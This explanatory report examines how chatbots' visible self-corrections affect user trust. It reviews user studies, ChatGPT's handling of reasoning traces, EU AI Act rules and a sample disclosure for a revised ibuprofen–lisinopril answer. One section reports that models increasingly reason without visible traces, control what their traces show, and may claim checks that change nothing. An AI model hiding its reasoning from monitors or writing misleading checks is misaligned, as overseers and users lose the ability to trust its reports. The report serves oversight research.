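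Palod and colleagues say that reasoning traces also make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is correct, but their figures don't support this. The traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Overall, people who saw a trace judged answers correctly 60.4% of the time, the same as people who saw arguments for and against the answer.

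People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against the revision. This suggests that a chatbot could help users by giving reasons to doubt a revision as well as reasons to accept it. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so a fall of 7 points could be due to chance.

Showing sources reduced acceptance of wrong trivia answers by 10 points and slightly increased acceptance of right ones, but most of this benefit disappeared when an explanation accompanied the sources. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they support a claim poorly.

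Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. Clicking probably helped, though the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

Contradictions can also make people less likely to accept a wrong answer. In one response, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and all three came with wrong answers, so Kim and colleagues couldn't test whether a contradiction would also make people less likely to accept a right answer.

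This matters for self-correction because a revised answer contradicts the first one, whether or not it is better. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that, in a related experiment with Theta, inconsistency made participants less confident but had no reliable effect on their accuracy. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, even when its reasoning was flawed.

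### Does visible correction build trust or damage it?

Results from Sen and Lee and from Klein and colleagues suggest that self-correction builds trust. Some participants in Sun and colleagues' study said they valued seeing a model correct itself. Sen and Lee also cite an experiment in which people judged agents that corrected their errors to be more capable than agents that made none.

By contrast, some of Sun and colleagues' participants became wary when the reasoning didn't match the answer, and Martell and colleagues' participants said they still distrusted the model even though its later answers were right. *ReTrace* (2025) tested ways of displaying reasoning traces. Some of its participants had more doubts after seeing a model check itself repeatedly, but most of the others said that seeing the steps made them more confident.

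Much of this disagreement probably comes from different comparisons. Sen and Lee compared self-correction with a correction from someone else, and Klein and colleagues compared admitting a mistake with not addressing it. Martell and colleagues compared trust after an error with trust before it. A chatbot could lose trust by making a mistake, recover some of it by admitting the mistake, and still end up less trusted than if it had been right the first time. The experiment with error-free agents is harder to reconcile with this explanation, but that experiment's errors may have been minor.

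Whether more trust is a good thing depends on how often revisions make answers right rather than wrong. In Zhang's audit, when revision changed whether an answer was right, it corrected a wrong answer 90% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B on math problems, but only 43% of the time for Llama 3.1 70B on yes/no questions. Users would be right to welcome the smaller model's revisions on math and to be suspicious of the larger model's on yes/no questions, even if both models used the same words.

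### The experiment that would settle it

A better test would include revisions that introduce errors as well as revisions that fix them. Participants would see a first answer and then a revised one, with the same apology and expression of certainty every time. The chatbot would mostly correct wrong answers for one group and mostly replace right answers with wrong ones for another. Half of each group would also learn how reliable the chatbot's revisions were, either from a stated success rate or by seeing the right answer after each question. A third group would see only the final answers, to isolate the effect of seeing the correction.

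The researchers would then record how often people accepted true revisions and how often they accepted false ones. If visible correction raised both rates equally, it would increase trust without helping people judge when to rely on the chatbot. If it raised only the acceptance of true revisions, it would be useful to them. Users couldn't tell which revision to accept from a success rate alone, but knowing the rate should make them more cautious with the chatbot whose revisions mostly make its answers worse.

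In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with advice instead of revisions. People answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. In the fifth, either kind could argue for a right or a wrong answer, to test how much its record mattered. When participants saw the right answer after each conversation, they followed the assistant with the accurate record 67% of the time and the one with the inaccurate record 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the two assistants. If people treat revisions the same way, they would trust a chatbot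 whose revisions make its answers worse about as much as one whose revisions improve them, unless they could find out which was which.

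## What products and laws tell users about revised answers

Users who knew how often a chatbot's revisions were right could decide how far to trust them. ChatGPT's general notice to users doesn't give that information, and the main transparency rule for chatbots in the European Union's AI Act doesn't require it. Users do get a warning that the system makes mistakes, a notice that it is an AI, and sometimes a summary of its reasoning. Researchers have tested several designs that give users more information, but mostly on unrevised answers.

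### What ChatGPT shows when an answer changes

Suppose a user asks whether they can take ibuprofen with lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. The model first concludes that the combination is safe. It then reconsiders and advises asking a pharmacist, because ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective and can harm the kidneys. What the user sees depends on when the model revises its answer.

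If one of OpenAI's hosted models revises its answer in the reasoning trace, the user sees only the revised answer, because OpenAI hides the raw trace. Developers who build products on GPT-5.5 and similar models can see how many tokens the model spent on reasoning, according to OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, which gives an example of 1,024 out of 1,186 output tokens. But a long trace doesn't mean that the model found an error, since Kang and colleagues found that most reflection repeats an answer the model already has. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 system card that its reasoning models learn in training to "recognize their mistakes", but a user can't infer from this that the model caught a mistake in a particular answer.

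ChatGPT users can also see a summary of the trace, as OpenAI described in its system card for o1. In other companies' products, the developer has to request the summary. A summary that mentioned kidneys would suggest that the model had considered the risk. Many summaries are less useful. The guide includes one for a question about the capital of France, and much of it is about whether to mention the city's charm.

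A missing summary is even harder to interpret. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone apparently on the company's staff explains that two older models sometimes left out the summary even though they had reasoned, particularly when they had access to tools.

GPT-5.5 can also change its answer after the user has seen part of it, because it can write visible text, go back to reasoning and then write more. A user might read "These are generally fine together, but I'll check" and close the app before the revised answer arrives. Developers can label early remarks as "commentary" and the completed answer as "final_answer". OpenAI warns that without these labels, a program may treat an early remark as the final answer. Neither label means "withdrawn", so developers who want users to notice a reversal must show it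 another way.

Finally, the model may correct itself in a later message, perhaps because the user asked "Are you sure?" The user can then compare both answers, but the model may see less of its earlier work than the user assumes. In the guide's illustration of a conversation, each new turn includes the earlier visible text but not the earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* gives similar instructions for the company's open models. If ChatGPT works this way, a model that writes "I overlooked the kidney risk" can't reread the reasoning behind its first answer, so its explanation is a reconstruction, though it may be right.

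### Why visible reasoning is incomplete evidence of checking

Even a user who could read the whole trace might not see all the checking. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The institute is mainly worried that developers' monitoring programs will miss harmful behavior. In the technical report behind this finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

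Researchers can measure how well a model reasons without written working by making it answer at once. They then estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that the model gets right half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and AISI's estimate, for math alone, is 30 minutes. The paper's estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the test tasks. Still, even its low end is more than double the 7 minutes that the same researchers, using data up to April 2026, had predicted models might pass by 2028.

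A model that can do this much unseen could probably also check the ibuprofen answer without writing about it, so a trace with no sign of checking doesn't prove that the model didn't check. A model can also write "let me double-check" when the check has no effect on its answer, and trusting such a check is more dangerous for users than missing one that the model didn't write down. Newer models are better at controlling what they write. The Stack quotes the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that AISI's tests found Astra "has greater control over what appears in that reasoning".

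Both trends will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models perform better without written reasoning as pretraining makes them better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can give them more control over their written reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

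These tests measure what models can do, not how often ChatGPT checks an answer without showing it in ordinary use. A trace is still some evidence that a check happened, especially if it includes something the model couldn't have made up, such as search output that contradicts the draft. A sentence saying that the model is checking its answer is much weaker evidence.

### General warnings, confidence and track records

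The simplest disclosure is a general warning. In *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT can sound confident when it is wrong, and to treat its output as "a first draft, not a final source". In separate advice on responsible use, OpenAI recommends opening links and verifying details. This is sensible advice, and useful to people who don't know that chatbots make things up. But the warning applies equally to both ibuprofen answers, so it can't help users choose between them. OpenAI cites no user study of the warning's effect.

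A statement of confidence at least applies to a particular answer. But in Sun and colleagues' experiment, an added sentence of certainty or doubt affected acceptance more than a flawed rationale did, which is a reason to be wary of such statements. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) cites a more encouraging 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and improved their judgments. Statements of confidence can help people decide which answers to trust only if the model expresses more doubt about its wrong answers than about its right ones.

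The alternative is to tell people how well the system has done on similar tasks. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), 272 people predicted whether individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. A control group worked alone, and four groups had help from a program that was right 80% of the time. One of the four saw only the program's predictions. The other three also saw either its overall accuracy, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy for similar individuals.

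People made better predictions with any of the three kinds of information than without it. The confidence scores and the accuracy figures for similar individuals also helped them tell when to follow the program, even though the researchers had made both signals misleading for half of the program's errors. The accuracy figures seemed to help slightly more.

The experiment differed greatly from using a chatbot. The program made yes/no predictions from a table of facts, and participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. Real users rarely get that feedback, and Jones and colleagues found that people could hardly tell a reliable assistant from an unreliable one without it. The idea would also need adapting for revisions. For a user who has just seen an answer change, the system's overall accuracy is less useful than the share of its changes on similar questions that made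 the answer right.

### Two conflicting answers side by side

A product could also show the first and revised answers together. In the closest test of this, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024, *One vs. Many*) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants then read one, two or three ChatGPT-generated passages. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany.

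People who saw conflicting passages thought the AI was less capable. Their scores on comprehension questions were similar to other participants' scores, but were higher once the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as how many of the passages were correct. This benefit appeared with two passages but not three. One participant wrote that the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information".

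Lee and colleagues also counted how many people abandoned their own initial answer for the one that most of the passages gave. Adding up their counts gives this comparison:

| Passages | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three passages, one of which disagreed | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

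When nothing contradicted the AI, nearly everyone followed it, even people who had known the right answer. A dissenting passage made people more cautious, but by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong, so they relied on the AI less without getting better at judging when to rely on it. The groups are small, so a modest difference between the two columns could have gone unnoticed.

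The table omits the case most like a revision, with one right passage and one wrong one, because neither answer had a majority. The participants also had no reason to think one passage was a correction of the other. People who know which answer is newer may simply prefer it.

People also did worse on the main question when the first passage they read was wrong. The wrong answer likewise comes first when a chatbot corrects a reply the user has already read.

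### Hiding the doubtful parts

Do and Geyer tested the opposite approach, removing doubtful claims before the user sees them. They gave 148 IBM employees short biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the claims were wrong. Each participant read four biographies, each with a link to the person's Wikipedia page, and judged one statement about each person.

One group saw the plain text. A second saw the wrong facts highlighted in orange, and a third saw the right ones highlighted in blue. The fourth group saw "[..]" in place of each wrong fact. The fifth saw vaguer versions of the wrong facts, so "moving to Paris in 1950" might become "moving to another country in the 1950s".

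| Design | Trust (out of 5) | Statements judged correctly | Link opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| Wrong facts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| Right facts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| Wrong facts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| Wrong facts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

Removing wrong facts or making them vague raised trust compared with all the other designs. People also judged more statements correctly with these designs than when the wrong facts were highlighted in orange, but the improvement over plain text wasn't statistically significant. Surprisingly, marking the errors didn't help. Perhaps people who saw the highlights felt less need to check Wikipedia, but the difference in link use could be due to chance.

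The results have a simpler explanation than the better calibrated trust that Do and Geyer infer from them. Human annotators had already identified the wrong facts, so their labels were a kind of oracle label. Once the researchers had removed those facts, a participant could do very well by accepting whatever was in the text and rejecting whatever wasn't. The experiment shows that people benefit from a more accurate text, but not that they became better at judging it.

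A real product would have to rely on an imperfect detector, which would hide some true claims and leave some false ones visible. Chain-of-Verification, for example, deleted many correct names along with the wrong ones. If the higher trust persisted, users would also trust the remaining errors more. Hiding a passage also doesn't help a user who has already read it and acted on it, for example by taking ibuprofen.

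### A record of what changed

A fuller disclosure would record what changed, why, and on what evidence. None of these three experiments included one. OpenAI's confessions are similar, but they describe failures in a single answer rather than changes between two answers.

In a record of a revised answer, the old answer, the new answer and any search results are much more trustworthy than the stated reason for the change. A program can copy the answers and search results from its log without relying on the model's account of itself. For the reason, the log contains only what the model wrote, and a model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the change.

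The evidence behind a revised answer is the part most worth showing to users. In CRITIC, most of the improvement on factual questions came from the search engine, so it would help users just to know whether the model revised its answer using new information or only by reviewing what it had already written.

A record of every change in a long trace would be unreadable, though. It would make more sense to record only the changes that could affect what the user does, particularly those made after the first answer has appeared.

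### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious from the context. Companies must also mark generated content, including text, in a form that software can detect. Neither rule requires them to tell users whether an answer is reliable.

Articles 13 and 15 come closer, but they apply only to high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and their instructions must state that level and how the company measured it. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover the system's limitations as well, along with the known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy.

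Legislators postponed the high-risk rules in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking generated content (Article 50) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for some systems already on the market |
| Accuracy and known limits (Articles 13 and 15), for listed uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
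| Accuracy and known limits (Articles 13 and 15), for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The duty to tell people about the AI is therefore already in force. Mills (2026) confirms in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the amendments didn't delay it.

Whether a system counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends mainly on what the company intends it for. A product sold for diagnosis is much more likely to qualify than a general chatbot, which doesn't become high-risk just because someone asks it about ibuprofen. Even when a product does qualify, the instructions required by Article 13 go to the organization that uses it, such as a hospital, and the patient may never see them.

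None of the three articles mentions self-correction. Article 15 covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased output becomes its later input, but only for systems that keep learning after their release. A chatbot that rereads its draft uses its output as input without learning anything, so the rule doesn't obviously apply.

The accuracy figure required by Article 15 of the EU AI Act could hide the effect of revision, because a system may correct some answers and make as many others wrong. Technical standards could require companies to report the two counts separately. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the harmonized standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

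### A sample disclosure for a medical answer

A chatbot that had already told the user that ibuprofen was safe with lisinopril might show this notice with its revised answer:

> This answer replaces the one you saw at 10:42. The earlier answer was "Yes, you can take ibuprofen with lisinopril." The new answer is "Ask a pharmacist first. Ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective and can harm your kidneys." Before changing its answer, the system found this passage in the lisinopril leaflet: [exact words, with a link]. The system doesn't know your dose, how well your kidneys work or what else you take, so it's best to speak to a pharmacist or doctor before taking these medicines together. In our latest test on questions about combining medicines, [number] of 100 changed answers went from wrong to right, [number] from right to wrong, and [number] from one wrong answer to another.

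A program can use the chat log to generate a notice such as "This answer replaces the one you saw at 10:42", so the notice doesn't depend on the model's honesty or memory. It matters most to users who have already acted on the first answer. The notice should avoid the word "corrected", because that would imply that the new answer is better, which the notice doesn't establish.

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that seeing both the original and revised answers may make people read more carefully, but that it will also make them more cautious about the AI in general, including when the revision is right. The program should quote both answers exactly, because a model's paraphrase could make the change look smaller than it was.

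The log can show that the search came before the change, but not that it caused the change. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* warns that ChatGPT can misunderstand or misquote its sources, so the program should copy the passage directly from the leaflet. It should also display the passage on the screen, since most people in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' trivia experiment never clicked on a source. The notice leaves out the model's own explanation because, in that experiment, adding an explanation removed most of the benefit of showing sources. If the system did not search, the notice should state that the system had no new information when it changed its answer.

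A product could tell users what information the system lacks. This statement is accurate if the user hasn't supplied the information, which the user can easily confirm. Article 13 would require this kind of limitation to appear in the instructions for a high-risk system, but here the patient would see it. The evidence that it would help is weak. Do and Geyer's orange highlights also marked weak spots, and people who saw them did no better.

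Behzad and colleagues' experiment supports giving people figures for similar cases, although it involved income predictions. The figures would have to come from the current model and from questions like this one, with pharmacists or doctors judging the answers. Figures from another task won't do, because Zhang's audit shows that the share of revisions that help varies greatly between models and tests. The number of changes from one wrong answer to another matters here because a revised dose can still be dangerous. A company without such figures should leave out the sentence about test results, and shouldn't replace it with "I have double-checked and I'm now confident".

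**"Speak to a pharmacist or doctor"** serves as a general warning but gives the user a specific step to take. Some people will ignore it, just as many of Do and Geyer's participants never opened the Wikipedia link. But the advice doesn't depend on the revision being right. If ibuprofen turns out to be fine for this user, they will only have had a short conversation.
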